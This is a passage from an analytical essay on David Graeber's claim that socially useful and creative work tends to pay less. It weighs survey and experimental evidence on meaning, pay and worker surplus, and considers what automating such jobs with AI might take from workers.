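# David Graeber on meaningful but poorly paid work, and what it implies for automating creative and caring jobs

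## Graeber's argument and the terms it uses

David Graeber (1961–2020) was an American anthropologist and anarchist, best known for arguing that many modern jobs are pointless. He also thought that most people badly want work that helps others or is worth doing for its own sake, that such work tends to pay less the more good it does, and that much of the public has come to see this as right. This theory is relevant now that AI systems write, draw, translate and tutor. If nurses and illustrators stay in badly paid work because it gives them something besides pay, replacing them could take that away, and wage statistics would show only a small loss.

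Graeber's theory draws on his own life more than is usual for an academic. His father spent most of his career in offset printing shops. Graeber won a scholarship to Andover, an elite boarding school, in the 1970s and later got a job at Yale. In *Army of Altruists*, Graeber (2007) described this route as increasingly unusual in the United States. He lost the Yale job in the mid-2000s. By his account in *Bullshit Jobs* (Graeber, 2018), the university pushed him out for backing graduate students who were trying to form a union. In 2011 he took part in Occupy Wall Street, the protest camp in Manhattan against the power of finance, and by 2018 he was a professor at the London School of Economics. He disliked putting policy proposals in his books because reviewers then treated the proposal as the argument.

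### From 2007 to 2018

Graeber's theory began in 2007 with the question of why so many working-class Americans had voted for George W. Bush, who came from one of the most privileged families in the country. He argued that they resented the liberal professions more than they resented the rich, and that this made sense. A mechanic in Nebraska can imagine his child getting rich, however unlikely that is, but not becoming an international human rights lawyer or a drama critic for *The New York Times*. Anyone who chooses a career for reasons other than money, such as one in charities, publishing, art or investigative reporting, has to work unpaid for the first year or two, and a mechanic's family can't afford that.

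Graeber's argument rests on the claim that many people, especially the less well-off, live with "frustrated desires to do good in the world". A fellow anthropologist's account of American soldiers growing euphoric over the schoolrooms they had repaired near their bases helped persuade him of this. He thought people put up with dull jobs and cut-throat competition so that they could give things away afterwards to their children, to their friends or, if they became very rich, to museums. Selflessness was therefore "the prize", whereas social scientists tend to explain generous acts as selfish strategies. *Value, politics and democracy in the United States* (Graeber, 2011) repeats the case for academic readers and makes it more general, arguing that the careers closed to the mechanic's child are the ones that let people pursue any form of value other than the economic kind. Neither text contains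 a general rule about pay. Both describe the work people long for as scarce and taken by the well-off.

Graeber set out the rule about pay in "On the Phenomenon of Bullshit Jobs", an essay published in August 2013. *Strike!*, a new radical magazine, had asked him for something provocative, and he later admitted writing the essay on a hunch. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted that technology would bring a fifteen-hour working week by the end of the century. Graeber thought technology had made that possible, but that society had filled the freed hours with administrative jobs whose holders secretly thought them useless.

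Well into the essay he remarked on what seemed to him a general rule: the more obviously someone's work benefits other people, the less it is likely to pay. To get a sense of it, he suggested, imagine a whole occupation vanishing overnight. If nurses, garbage collectors or mechanics went, the result would be immediate disaster. A world without science-fiction writers or ska musicians would be a lesser place. It is much less clear who would suffer if the lobbyists and private equity bosses disappeared. (His list of the dispensable included actuaries, and he later conceded that he had been unfair to them.)

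The magazine's web page received more than a million hits and crashed repeatedly, and within weeks the essay had been translated into at least a dozen languages. The polling firm YouGov used the essay's wording to ask British workers whether their jobs made a meaningful contribution to the world, and 37 percent said they did not. Graeber then collected hundreds of accounts from people who thought their jobs were worthless, and he based his 2018 book on them.

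Most of the book is about useless jobs, but chapter 6 returns to useful ones. Graeber explains there that he first noticed the rule about pay during Occupy. Supporters who worked too much to spend time in the camp kept complaining that people who spend their lives caring for others end up too poor, and too deep in debt, to care for their own families. He cites two attempts to estimate how much social value various jobs create or destroy for each dollar or pound of pay, and then asks what could explain the pattern. In chapter 7, on politics, he argues that people in pointless jobs resent people in useful ones, partly out of what he calls moral envy, meaning resentment of someone for behaving better than oneself. He ends by suggesting a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

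### The terms

Graeber opened the first chapter with Kurt, who worked for a subcontractor of a subcontractor of a subcontractor of the German military. When a soldier moved two rooms down the hall, Kurt would rent a car and drive 100 to 500 kilometres to move the soldier's computer, though he knew the soldier could have carried it. He would unhook the computer, seal it in a box, have someone from a logistics firm carry the box to the new room, hook the computer up again and drive home.

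Graeber built his definition in stages from cases like this. He began with employment "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the employee cannot justify its existence. A Mafia hit man does more harm than good, but it feels wrong to call his a bullshit job, partly because he hardly pretends to be doing anyone a favour. Graeber therefore added a condition that the employee must feel obliged, as part of the job, to pretend that the work has a purpose. A *bullshit job* is thus paid employment that the worker privately thinks is pointless or harmful but has to pretend is not. Graeber believed there was a fact of the matter about whether a job does any good, but he took the worker's own view as the best available evidence because nobody has found an adequate way to measure it.

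Graeber used a different term, *shit jobs*, for work that needs doing but that employers reward badly. His example was the cleaners at his own university, who were employed by an outside agency. The chemicals often damaged their hands, and they lost pay if the damage kept them at home. They still took some pride in knowing that the university could not run without them. Graeber found it odd that people constantly confused the two terms, because he thought they were almost opposites. Bullshit jobs often come with good salaries, pleasant offices and a respectable title. The worry about automation concerns useful work, not bullshit jobs like Kurt's.

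Two kinds of useful work matter most for that worry. *Caring work* is paid work whose main point is to help or look after people, such as nursing, teaching and childcare; some researchers call it prosocial work. Graeber often used the idea much more broadly. He counted station attendants as carers and, in a sense, bridge builders too, since people build bridges because they care about someone who wants to cross the river. *Creative work* is paid work that makes something new, such as writing, illustration, music, translation and research. Graeber had no single term for it, and it enters his theory through a distinction between two senses of an ordinary word.

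Graeber distinguishes *value*, which money measures, from *values* such as beauty, truth, justice, piety and family loyalty. Value lets people say that a certain amount of pig iron equals a certain number of pedicures. He thought people prize values precisely because they have no exchange rate with anything else. One monk may be more pious than another, but it would be bizarre to say that he is five times more pious. Childcare at home, charity, political activism and most art and science belong with values, and most people do them unpaid. Graeber thought the two overlap in practice, since artists and priests often want money and businessmen take pride in their honour. But the distinction shaped how he saw badly paid work, because a painter and a nursery teacher have both tried to earn a living (value) from something people are supposed to do for its own sake (values).

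*Social value* is the good a piece of work does for other people, whatever it pays. Some of the workers whose accounts Graeber collected used the phrase unprompted. A telemarketer wrote that the job had none. A man who had spent hundreds of hours checking loyalty-card data for nonexistent mistakes said he would have felt differently about organ-transplant registrations, or tickets to the Glastonbury music festival. Graeber took the festival example seriously because he thought social value lay in bringing people together as much as in making them richer or healthier. He insisted that no one can measure social value and that any two workers would describe it a little differently, but also that price is no substitute for it. Someone who gets $40,000 a year for playing computer games at a desk knows that the games are not worth $40,000 to the company, so the market can be badly wrong in at least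 the one area that worker knows best.

*Meaning* is the worker's own sense that the work has a point. Graeber reported that in most of his correspondents' accounts, "meaningful" was another word for "helpful". That fits a nurse better than a composer, who may find a point in the music before anyone has heard it, so the term has to be a little broader for creative work than it was for him. *Recognition* is other people's acknowledgement that the work, or the person doing it, deserves respect. A worker can have either without the other. The university cleaners knew that their work mattered but got very little respect for it. The holders of well-paid bullshit jobs, on Graeber's account, get honour and prestige but feel like frauds.

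Automating a task is also different from automating a whole job. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and a machine can take over one and leave the rest to a person. The effect on the job depends on which task the machine takes over. Graeber complained that nurses spend most of their shifts on paperwork. Software that did the paperwork would give nurses more time with patients, while software that talked to patients and left nurses to fill in the forms would remove most of what made the job worth having. Automating the whole job would remove the nurse altogether. Claims about how automation affects meaning are hard to assess unless it is clear which of these cases they refer to.

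### The argument in five steps

Graeber never numbered his premises. With the extra steps that a conclusion about machines requires, the argument goes like this:

1. People want to do good or to create. Graeber held this from 2007 onwards.
2. Work of that kind pays less the more it benefits others. This is Graeber's rule of 2013, and it is convenient to call it the *inverse relation*.
3. The pay is low because many willing workers compete for the jobs, or because people think good work should be its own reward. The explanation from competition belongs mainly to economists, and the moral one is Graeber's.
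4. So a good part of what these workers get from the job is not money. Graeber held this in substance.
5. So automating the work destroys something that wages do not show. Graeber did not argue this, and others have added it.

In step 1, Graeber is describing people in market societies, who he thought miss altruism when they spend their days on things that seem to help nobody. He did not think that either altruism or selfishness was part of human nature. He thought the two ideas developed together, in reaction to each other, when money and impersonal markets appeared in the ancient world, and that people deal with friends, relatives and enemies out of a much messier mixture of motives, such as pride, spite, loyalty and shame. Graeber wrote less about the desire to create than about the desire to help. He mentioned it mostly when listing beauty and truth among the things that poor children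 cannot afford to pursue for a living.

The inverse relation in step 2 describes a tendency. Graeber named doctors as the most obvious exception in both 2013 and 2018, and in the book he added many plumbers and electricians, who do useful work and earn quite well. He also granted that some badly paid work is fairly pointless. He believed workers knew the rule themselves. He suspected that, if asked, they would agree that the two most important things a job provides are money for the bills and a chance to contribute something to the world, and that more of one usually means less of the other.

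People tend to confuse two different explanations of step 3. Economists explain it by workers' preferences, without assuming that anyone has an opinion about what carers deserve. Suppose an insurance office and a nursery need staff with the same skills, and the office pays £30,000. If enough people would rather look after children, even for £24,000, the nursery can fill its posts at that salary. The £6,000 difference is a *compensating differential*, the pay people give up for a job they like or the extra they demand for one they dislike. If more people came to want the nursery job, the gap could widen.

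Graeber argued that supply and demand could not fully explain pay, because American nurses earned much less than corporate lawyers despite "an acute shortage of trained nurses and a glut of law school graduates". He credited this point to the writer Peter Frase, who had made it in reply to Alex Tabarrok, an economist who had attacked the 2013 essay for bad economic reasoning. Graeber's own reply to Tabarrok was that the essay contained no economic reasoning, since he had only pointed out the pattern and had not tried to explain it.

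In 2013 Graeber offered one explanation, for the case of an old school friend, a gifted poet and indie-rock singer who had lost his record contract and become a corporate lawyer. Graeber suggested that society has little demand for poet-musicians and an endless demand for corporate lawyers because the richest 1 percent control most of the disposable wealth, and the market reflects what they think is important. This explanation is based on who has money to spend and doesn't consider how many people want to be musicians.

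In Graeber's moral explanation, people ask of any job, more or less silently, whether there is a reason to do it other than the money. If there is, they think the worker has already had part of the reward and shouldn't expect a middle-class salary as well. By the same reasoning, someone stuck in pointless or harmful work deserves extra for putting up with it. This gives the same pattern as the economists' compensating differential, in which pleasant jobs pay less and unpleasant jobs pay more, which is probably why readers so often confuse the two. But economists say that workers accept lower pay because they like the job, whereas Graeber says that other people judge they should be paid less because they like it.

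A shortage of nurses should show whether their pay is held down by competition among willing workers or by a shared belief about what they deserve. If competition is the cause, pay should rise, but if the belief is the cause, pay can stay low while posts go unfilled.

Graeber did not clearly treat the moral belief as a cause of the inverse relation. He first explained the relation in half a sentence, saying he believed that class power and class loyalty had a great deal to do with it. He then said that what disturbed him most was the belief that virtue should be its own reward, because it makes people accept the pattern. By chapter 7 he had moved closer to treating the belief as a cause, writing that people see any gratification in a job as lowering its value and take this to justify lower pay. He seems to have thought that power keeps the pay down and the belief keeps people from objecting,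 though he never separated the two carefully.

Step 4 is that the job gives these workers something besides wages. Graeber described a choice faced by women like Annie, one of the people who wrote to him. She gave up teaching preschool and ended up highlighting forms for a medical-cost management company, in an office where junior staff were not allowed to speak. He wrote that women in her position can do useful work while society tells them that the gratification is its own reward and leaves them to work out how to pay the rent, or they can take degrading work that covers the rent.

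Economists can put a monetary value on this gratification and use it to calculate *worker surplus*, which is how much better off someone is in a job, counting both pay and meaning, than in the next best job open to them. If a woman at the nursery earns £24,000, could earn £30,000 at the insurance office, and values looking after children at £12,000 a year on top of her pay, her surplus is 24,000 + 12,000 − 30,000, or £6,000. A colleague who values the work at £6,000 has a surplus of zero and would be no worse off at the insurance office. Both earn the same wage, so their wage doesn't show which of them would mind losing the job. Graeber would have disliked this calculation because it converts values into monetary value, but he would have recognised the gratification it is meant to measure.

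Low pay is also stronger evidence of a large unpaid reward on the economists' account than on Graeber's. If workers accept £6,000 less to do a job, they must think its other rewards are worth at least that much. But if carers are paid little because employers and the public have decided they deserve little, or because they have no better offer, then low pay is evidence of those attitudes and of weak bargaining power. The unpaid reward then has to be established some other way, for instance by asking the workers.

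Step 5 goes beyond anything Graeber wrote. He considered it a sign of an irrational economy that people treat the end of drudgery as a problem, and he doubted that most of us would ever want machines to do caring work, so he had little reason to ask what a nurse would lose to one. The step also requires two further assumptions. The first is that machines will take over the meaningful parts of a job rather than the paperwork. The second is that people who lose those parts will not find them again outside paid employment. Graeber was more hopeful about this. Given a basic income, he expected most people to go on doing something useful, and he could well imagine some choosing to become dental assistants, tugboat operators or even sewage plant inspectors.

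## Whether people want work that helps others or creates something

Graeber traced his idea that people want to do good to a lecture about American military bases overseas, given, according to him, by Catherine Lutz, an anthropologist at Brown University who studied them. Many of the bases sent soldiers out to repair schoolrooms or give local people free dental check-ups. The army had started these programmes to improve relations with its neighbours, which they often failed to do much for. But the soldiers loved them, and some said that helping people was the reason they had joined. Lutz believed the army kept paying for the programmes because soldiers who took part were more likely to re-enlist. The military's own surveys couldn't confirm this, since they didn't list "helping people" as a reason for re-enlisting. Patriotism was the most high-minded reason listed, and it was the overwhelming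 favourite.

This evidence is thin. Graeber mentions no comparison with similar soldiers who stayed behind, and a day mending a village school may simply be more fun than a day on a base. He took the evidence as a hint that Americans, who talk as if everyone were out for money, might really be "frustrated altruists". In support, he noted that poor Americans give strangers a larger share of their income than rich ones do. He also guessed that a typical male wage earner gives away most of what he makes, with a third going to taxes and charity, another third to his children, and much of the rest to presents, parties and beer for the softball game. That guess overstates how much he gives away, since few people would call paying their taxes a gift.

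Graeber concluded that American society is "a battle over access to the right to behave altruistically". This implies that many people want to help others and can't, which is a stronger claim than that people enjoy helping. A fair test therefore has to measure how many workers want useful work and how many of them can't get it.

Graeber thought the longing for pure selflessness comes from living with markets, and he did not mean that people are altruists by nature. In parts of New Guinea and Amazonia where there was no money, he wrote, languages tended to have no words for "altruism" or "self-interest" but many for envy, pride and solidarity. An important man there might scheme with his cousins to get a fortune and then give it all to an enemy to humiliate him, which is neither selfish nor selfless in the usual sense. Missionaries there taught people to work for money, but also that money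 is unimportant. If Graeber was right, surveys of employees in market economies are the right place to look for this longing, and examples of selfish behaviour elsewhere don't count against it.

### The pleasure of being a cause

In *Bullshit Jobs*, Graeber tried to explain why many of the people who wrote to him were miserable even though they had good salaries and nothing to do. If people worked only for money, they should have been happy.

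In chapter 3, Graeber turned to Karl Groos, a German psychologist who wrote about children's play around 1900. Groos had noticed that babies are thrilled to discover that they can make something happen. A baby flails an arm, sees a pencil roll, and works out that the same movement will make it roll again. Groos called this the pleasure at being the cause and thought that play grew out of it. Graeber added later experiments in which researchers let babies produce an effect and then took that ability away. The babies got angry, then gave up, and finally withdrew from their surroundings. In chapter 4, Graeber used this to make sense of his correspondents' letters. On this view, someone whose work changes nothing is like the babies who lost that ability, and a salary doesn't make up for the loss.

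The pleasure babies take in being a cause fits a little awkwardly with what Graeber wrote in 2007, because they feel it before they know anything about markets. It also differs from the soldiers' wish to do good, since a baby that learns to push a cup off a table gets the same pleasure and helps nobody. Groos therefore gives Graeber a reason to think that people want to make things and have effects, as composers and carpenters do, but the wish to do good needs separate evidence.

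Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, came close to testing Groos's idea on adults. They paid 40 male Harvard undergraduates to build Bionicles, which are 40-piece Lego figures, for as long as they liked. Each student earned $2.00 for the first figure, and the pay fell by 11 cents with each one after that. Half the students' finished figures piled up on the desk, while for the rest the experimenter took each figure apart as the student built the next one, then handed him the same pieces again. Both groups could see a running count of how many they had built.

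The students who kept their figures built 10.6 on average, and those whose figures were taken apart built 7.2. The median student stopped at $1.01 a figure in the first group and $1.40 in the second, so taking the figures apart raised the pay needed for the same work by about 40 percent. Ariely and colleagues also paid other people to predict the result. Most guessed the direction correctly, but on average they expected a difference only half as large.

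Nobody needed the Lego figures in either group, because the experimenters deliberately compared no meaning at all with a very small amount of it and left aside jobs like medicine and teaching. So the experiment supports Groos better than it supports the story about the soldiers. Some students may also have stopped because they felt insulted. The experimenters remarked that ordering someone to do visibly pointless work is a good way to show who is boss. A student turning down another $1.30 at the end of an hour is weak evidence of how much salary a nurse would give up.

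### Who has a useful job and who wants one

Surveys of real workers are better evidence on the wish to do good. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2018) used the International Social Survey Programme, which in 2015 put the same questions to more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries. About 75 percent agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society", 8 percent disagreed, and 17 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. The 8 percent is far below the 37 percent of British workers who told YouGov that their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. The wording probably accounts for part of the gap, since a job can be useful to society without feeling like a contribution to the world. But even if every undecided worker thought their job useless, the total would be 25 percent, still below the YouGov figure.

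About 77 percent of the same workers said it was important or very important to have a job that is useful to society, which is good evidence for the first half of Graeber's claim. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Dur and van Lent found that only about 4 percent of all workers both cared about usefulness and thought their own job useless. Even if everyone who was undecided about their own job's usefulness also cared about it, these frustrated workers would make up about a fifth of the workforce, and the true share is probably well below that.

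A defender of Graeber could answer that a job can be useful to society and still not satisfy the wish to help others. Lutz's soldiers would probably have agreed that the army was useful, but they were happiest when they were repairing a school. A man who processes mortgage applications may be sure society needs mortgages and still wish he could see whom he was helping. The survey did not ask about that, so it can't show whether that wish is common.

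The few who do care and think their job useless are worse off. Dur and van Lent found that their job satisfaction was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, or 45 percent of a standard deviation, than that of similar workers with useful jobs, after allowing for pay, job security, stress and other conditions. The gap is about as large as the gain from having a secure job or good chances of promotion. They were also less proud of their work and more likely to be looking for another job. The drop in satisfaction was half as large among workers who said they didn't care about usefulness. European data also link feeling useless to poorer wellbeing.

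These findings are all correlations. A gloomy person may rate everything low, including the usefulness of their job. Dur and van Lent considered this a minor concern because the question about usefulness doesn't ask how people feel. That is reasonable, but people who are unhappy at work for other reasons may still start to doubt that their job is useful.

### How much pay people would give up

People can say in a survey that useful work is important without giving anything up for it. According to the business news outlet EnterpriseAM, more than 2,000 American professionals said they would give up an average of 23 percent of their future earnings for a job that was always meaningful. Economists who ask the question more carefully find much smaller figures.

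De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, asked representative samples of Dutch and German people for their *reservation wage*, the lowest pay at which they would accept a particular job. When the job was described as doing more good for other people, the average reservation wage fell by 5.5 percent in the Netherlands and 2.3 percent in Germany. Flexible working lowered it by 9.8 percent in Germany, so the average German would give up about four times as much pay for flexibility as for helping others.

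Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Fewer than half would give up any pay for a job that helped others more, and about 20 percent wanted to be paid extra for it. De Schouwer and colleagues suggest that workers may think it fair to get a share of the benefit when a job does more good, which is a better explanation than a dislike of helping. In the Netherlands, the half of respondents who cared most about fairness would give up 2.7 percent of their pay, against 9.6 percent for the other half. German respondents who scored high on altruism would give up 9.7 percent, while those who scored low wanted 4.7 percent more.

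Reservation wages, the lowest pay people would accept for a job, are likely to understate the desire to help others, though nobody knows by how much. A nurse who agreed with Graeber could long to help people and still refuse a lower wage, because she would think it an outrage to pay nurses less for wanting to help.

Kesternich, Schumacher and colleagues (2020), in *Work meaning and labor supply*, found a similar split in Germany. They offered people a one-hour job, randomly described as having either high or low significance for others. About a third of the respondents had said that meaning was very important to them, and they would do the high-significance job for around 18 percent less pay. Unemployed people wanted around 14 percent more for it. De Schouwer and Kesternich (2025), in *Work Meaning and the Flexibility Puzzle*, found that women cared more about meaning than men did and tended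 to move into more meaningful jobs. Dutch women valued meaning at 6.7 to 9.0 percent of their wages.

When people have to choose between money and meaning at work, most choose money. Ward, a researcher at the University of Illinois business school, ran eight studies with 4,177 people for *Choosing money over meaningful work*. Participants rated high pay and meaningful work as very important when asked about each separately, but they consistently preferred a well-paid job with little meaning to a badly paid one with a lot of it. This was partly because they expected the better-paid job to give them happier and more meaningful lives outside work.

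That last detail fits Graeber's claim that people put up with dull jobs so that they can be generous at home. But it also makes his view hard to refute. If some people become nurses to do good, and others become bankers to do good later for their own children, then no choice of career could count against him. It is more useful to ask how strongly people want to do good *at work*, and on Ward's evidence most want that less than they want a good salary.

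These are still mostly answers about hypothetical jobs, but there are some signs that people act on them. In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) compared Americans' hypothetical choices between jobs with the jobs they actually took, and the two broadly agreed. Americans would give up only a small part of their pay for meaningful work. Dutch and German respondents who would give up more pay for meaning were also more likely to work in sectors where many employees think they contribute a lot to society. *Meaning at Work* (2025) covers a firm that put white-collar employees through a programme called "Discover Your Purpose". Economists randomised the order in which 2,976 people took part and followed them for two years. Some of the poor performers improved and others left, including people with high pay and little sense of meaning. These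 people gave up actual income, though their employer had just encouraged them to think about their purpose.

### Wanting to create and wanting to be admired

Most of this research defines meaning as doing good for others, so it offers much less evidence about creative work. Some evidence suggests that meaning and helping others go together only in part. De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti (2025), in *What is Meaningful Work?*, used data that followed American workers over time and found that helping others was the most effective route to a sense of meaning. *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care About It* points to other sources, at least among Europeans, for whom income mattered rather little. Workers' freedom to decide things, their sense of being good at the job and their relations with colleagues accounted for about 60 percent of the differences in how meaningful they found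 their work, and a composer or a researcher can have all three without helping anyone.

Some people may want the status of being a novelist more than they want to write novels, a suspicion that nursing mostly doesn't raise. Graeber's own examples of creative work include a very prestigious job, drama critic for *The New York Times*. He thought people could be motivated by both status and generosity, and said that parents who pay for an exclusive kindergarten also want to do right by their children. But the mix of motives matters a great deal when working out what people would miss if a job vanished.

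For *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, and grouped those with jobs by what they rated most important about work. A third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, 26 percent pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of other people, and 17 percent status and recognition. The shares hardly varied with income, so poorer workers were about as likely as richer ones to put purpose first. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the research.

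The division overstates the non-financial motives. About a third of these workers gave their top score to two or three motives, and Jacobs broke each tie in favour of whichever was rarer in the workforce. Someone who rated both pay and purpose as very important therefore counts as putting purpose first. The survey also asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to quit. About 75 percent would leave for their full salary, and 20 percent would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Those who put purpose first were somewhat more likely to stay than those who put pay first, at 23 percent compared with 14 percent.

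People who put status first would quit for the least money, and 55 percent of them said they would then look for other work or start a business. They seem to have cared about having a position, but not much about the particular one they had. Those who put purpose first more often said they would volunteer or look after someone. But Jacobs didn't ask about artists or writers separately, and only one question measured status, so this can't show how many people in creative jobs want the work itself and how many want recognition.

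It may be impossible to separate the wish to help others completely from the wish to create something. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues paid MIT students to find pairs of letters on sheets of paper, starting at 55 cents a sheet and paying 5 cents less each time. Some students wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over and filed each one. Others handed in unnamed sheets, which the experimenter put on a pile without looking at them. A third group watched the experimenter shred their sheets immediately. The first group did 9.03 sheets on average, and almost half of them continued until the pay reached zero. The second group did 6.77 and the third 6.34, so having nobody look at the work was nearly as discouraging as seeing it destroyed. Perhaps the students wanted attention, or perhaps they took the filing as a sign that somebody had a use for the sheets.

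## Whether useful work is paid less

Useful work could pay badly even if people want it less than Graeber supposed, so his rule that a job tends to pay less the more it benefits others needs its own test. Someone who agrees with the rule may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Useful jobs pay less than other jobs on average.
2. Useful jobs pay less than other jobs that need similar workers.
3. Useful jobs pay less than they are worth.

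One of these claims can be true while another is false. A nurse may earn more than the average worker but less than an accountant who trained for as long. A childminder may earn the same as a warehouse packer and do work worth several times her wage. Graeber's wording best fits the claim about averages, but the dollar figures he quoted in support are estimates of how far a job's worth exceeds its pay.

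### Useful jobs and average pay

Graeber judged how useful an occupation is by asking what would happen if everyone in it vanished overnight. His original essay used nurses and mechanics as examples, and in 2018 he added bus drivers, firefighters and short-order chefs. If primary school teachers vanished, he thought, most children would celebrate for a day or two, but the long-term damage would be even worse. He didn't think losing hedge fund managers, political consultants or marketing gurus, many of whom earn very high salaries, would do similar harm.

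He also looked for real examples of this. New York's garbage collectors went on strike for ten days in 1968, and the city gave in because it had become uninhabitable. When a strike closed Ireland's banks for six months in 1970, people kept writing cheques, which passed from hand to hand as money. Graeber saw no obvious effect when Belgium went 541 days without a government, or when Uber had no chief executive, chief operating officer, chief financial officer or chief marketing officer.

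These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Belgium's regional governments kept working throughout, as Graeber admitted in a note. Uber lost a few senior people, and the managers below them stayed. The Irish presumably accepted one another's cheques because they expected the banks to reopen and honour them.

The vanishing test also favours work whose absence people notice quickly. If every medical researcher vanished tonight, hospitals would run as usual tomorrow and perhaps for years, and the loss would be the treatments nobody discovered. If novelists vanished, readers could rely on existing novels for even longer. The test works well for identifying the people who keep a city running day to day, many of whom do earn little, but it is a poor guide to the value of research and art.

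Graeber also judged whether a job was useful by asking the person doing it. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, did this on a large scale, and most of their results contradicted him. They used the European Working Conditions Surveys and counted a job as useless if an employee rarely or never had "the feeling of doing useful work". In 2015, only 4.8 percent of almost 30,000 employees in 28 countries gave that answer, down from about 7 percent in 2005. Graeber had assumed 20 to 50 percent when he developed his theory.

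Europeans in badly paid occupations were generally more likely to feel useless, which is the opposite of what the rule about pay predicts. Among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport, 15.2 percent felt useless, the highest share of 37 occupations. The share was 9.7 percent for refuse workers, whom the survey grouped with some other unskilled workers, and 8.1 percent for cleaners, although Graeber had used both as examples of people with obviously useful jobs. It was 1.9 percent for business and administration professionals and 2.1 percent for managers and professionals as a whole.

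The survey's broad categories hide some of the people Graeber had in mind. Only 1.3 percent of the group that included legal professionals felt their work was useless. But that group also included social and cultural professionals, so the figure could still be low even if a fair number of corporate lawyers felt that way. The results fit Graeber's argument best for caring work. Only 1.7 percent of teachers and 1.9 percent of personal care workers, whose pay is usually low, felt their work was useless.

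Refuse collectors are a harder case because Graeber's two methods give different results for them. A ten-day strike showed that New York needed them, yet European refuse workers were about five times as likely as business professionals to feel that their work was useless. Their treatment at work may partly explain this. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the research, employees were more likely to think their work useful if managers respected them, if they could use their own ideas and if they had enough time to do the job well. If a refuse collector's answer depends on his supervisor, it is weak evidence of the work's social value. In that case the ranking does not refute the rule, but Graeber's view that workers are the best judges of whether their jobs do any good is also weaker.

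The sociologist Simon Walo tried to separate the effect of an occupation from the effect of how employers treat people in it. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, he analysed a 2015 survey of 1,811 Americans in 21 kinds of job. About 19 percent said they never or rarely felt they were doing useful work and making a positive impact on community and society. That is about four times the European share, but the American question set a higher bar by asking about impact on society as well as useful work. When Walo compared workers whose jobs were equally routine, gave them equal freedom and were equally well managed, those in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless. Office assistants were 1.6 times as likely, and managers 1.9 times.

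Walo's results support Graeber's suspicion that something about office work itself makes people doubt its use. They give less support to his rule that more useful work tends to be paid less, because office assistants and many sales workers earn modest wages while managers and financiers earn a lot. Adjusting for working conditions makes sense if the question is whether cleaning is useful, but a cleaner with a banker's conditions is largely hypothetical, and office cleaners have bad conditions as well as low pay.

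Graeber conceded some exceptions to the pattern that useful work is paid less, above all doctors. He tried to play down that exception by pointing out that most of the gain in life expectancy since 1900 came from hygiene, nutrition and public health measures, so badly paid nurses and cleaners might do more for patients than doctors do. He admitted that he wasn't competent to say. The argument is a stretch, because clean water and better food improved health mostly outside hospitals.

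Besides plumbers and electricians, Graeber also counted star athletes and entertainers as exceptions because they make people happy. With so many well-paid exceptions, and so many low-paid labourers who doubt that their work matters, "useful jobs pay less on average" is at best a loose tendency. The exceptions don't count in the same way against the other two claims, because a rich doctor might still earn less than an equally able person in finance, or less than her work is worth.

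### Useful jobs and similar workers

Graeber compared the pay of nurses and corporate lawyers, but they differ in training, hours, background and much else, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the work from the effect of who does it. His comparison of academics with lawyers is a little fairer. He wrote that anyone who can spend seven years getting a PhD could have spent three in law school and started on several times the salary. That may be right, but someone who is good at medieval history may not be good at contract law.

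A better approach is to follow the same people as they move between jobs. *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2002) did this with a survey that tracked Americans aged 17 to 35 through the 1980s and early 1990s. The survey recorded each person's pay more than once, so the study could compare what someone earned in a caring job, such as teaching, counselling, health services or childcare, with what the same person earned in other work. This removes the effect of any fixed differences in ability or ambition. The study also allowed for education, experience and many features of the job and industry. Caring jobs still paid roughly 5 to 10 percent less, for both men and women.

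This is the best evidence for any version of Graeber's rule, but it covers young workers more than thirty years ago, and some people may take caring jobs when their careers are going badly for other reasons. The pay gap is also much smaller than the contrasts Graeber drew. On a salary of £30,000, it is between £1,500 and £3,000. That matters to someone paying rent, but it would explain only a small part of the difference between a nurse's pay and a corporate lawyer's.

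Wilmers and Zhang (2022), in *Values and Inequality*, compared American job advertisements that stressed the good the work would do with others that listed the same requirements. The prosocial jobs offered lower pay if they required a college degree, but there was no difference among jobs that didn't require one. They estimated that the lower pay in prosocial graduate jobs reduces American graduates' overall pay advantage by about 5 percent.

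Graeber's rule that more useful work tends to be paid less may describe teachers, charity managers and museum staff much better than cleaners or care assistants. A hospital cleaner earns very little, but so does someone who cleans an insurance office, and the insurance company doesn't pay extra to make up for the work being less meaningful. The hospital cleaner's pay is low because cleaning pays badly everywhere. Graeber tended not to distinguish this from the low pay that people accept in exchange for meaningful work.

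### Useful jobs and what they are worth

Even if similar workers earn nearly the same, a job's pay can differ greatly from the good it does. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who attacked Graeber's 2013 essay, thought Graeber had misunderstood how prices work. His Marginal Revolution post, *BS Jobs and BS Economics*, compares nurses and garbage collectors to water, which is essential but cheap, unlike diamonds, which are expensive baubles. Economists explain this by saying that a price follows the value of one more unit (the *marginal value*), not the total value. Water is so plentiful that one more litre is worth almost nothing, whereas diamonds are scarce. Tabarrok thought the same reasoning applied to labour, and he added that everyone would be much poorer if useful things were always expensive.

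Suppose, for example, that a town's hospital has 100 interchangeable nurses. The 20 in the emergency ward, whose work is most urgent, each do £500,000 worth of good a year for patients. The next 40 do £100,000 each, the next 30 do £50,000 each, and the last 10, who mostly make life more comfortable on quiet wards, do £32,000 each. If a nurse leaves the emergency ward, the hospital moves one over from a quiet ward and loses only £32,000 worth of care. It therefore has no reason to pay any nurse more than £32,000 a year.

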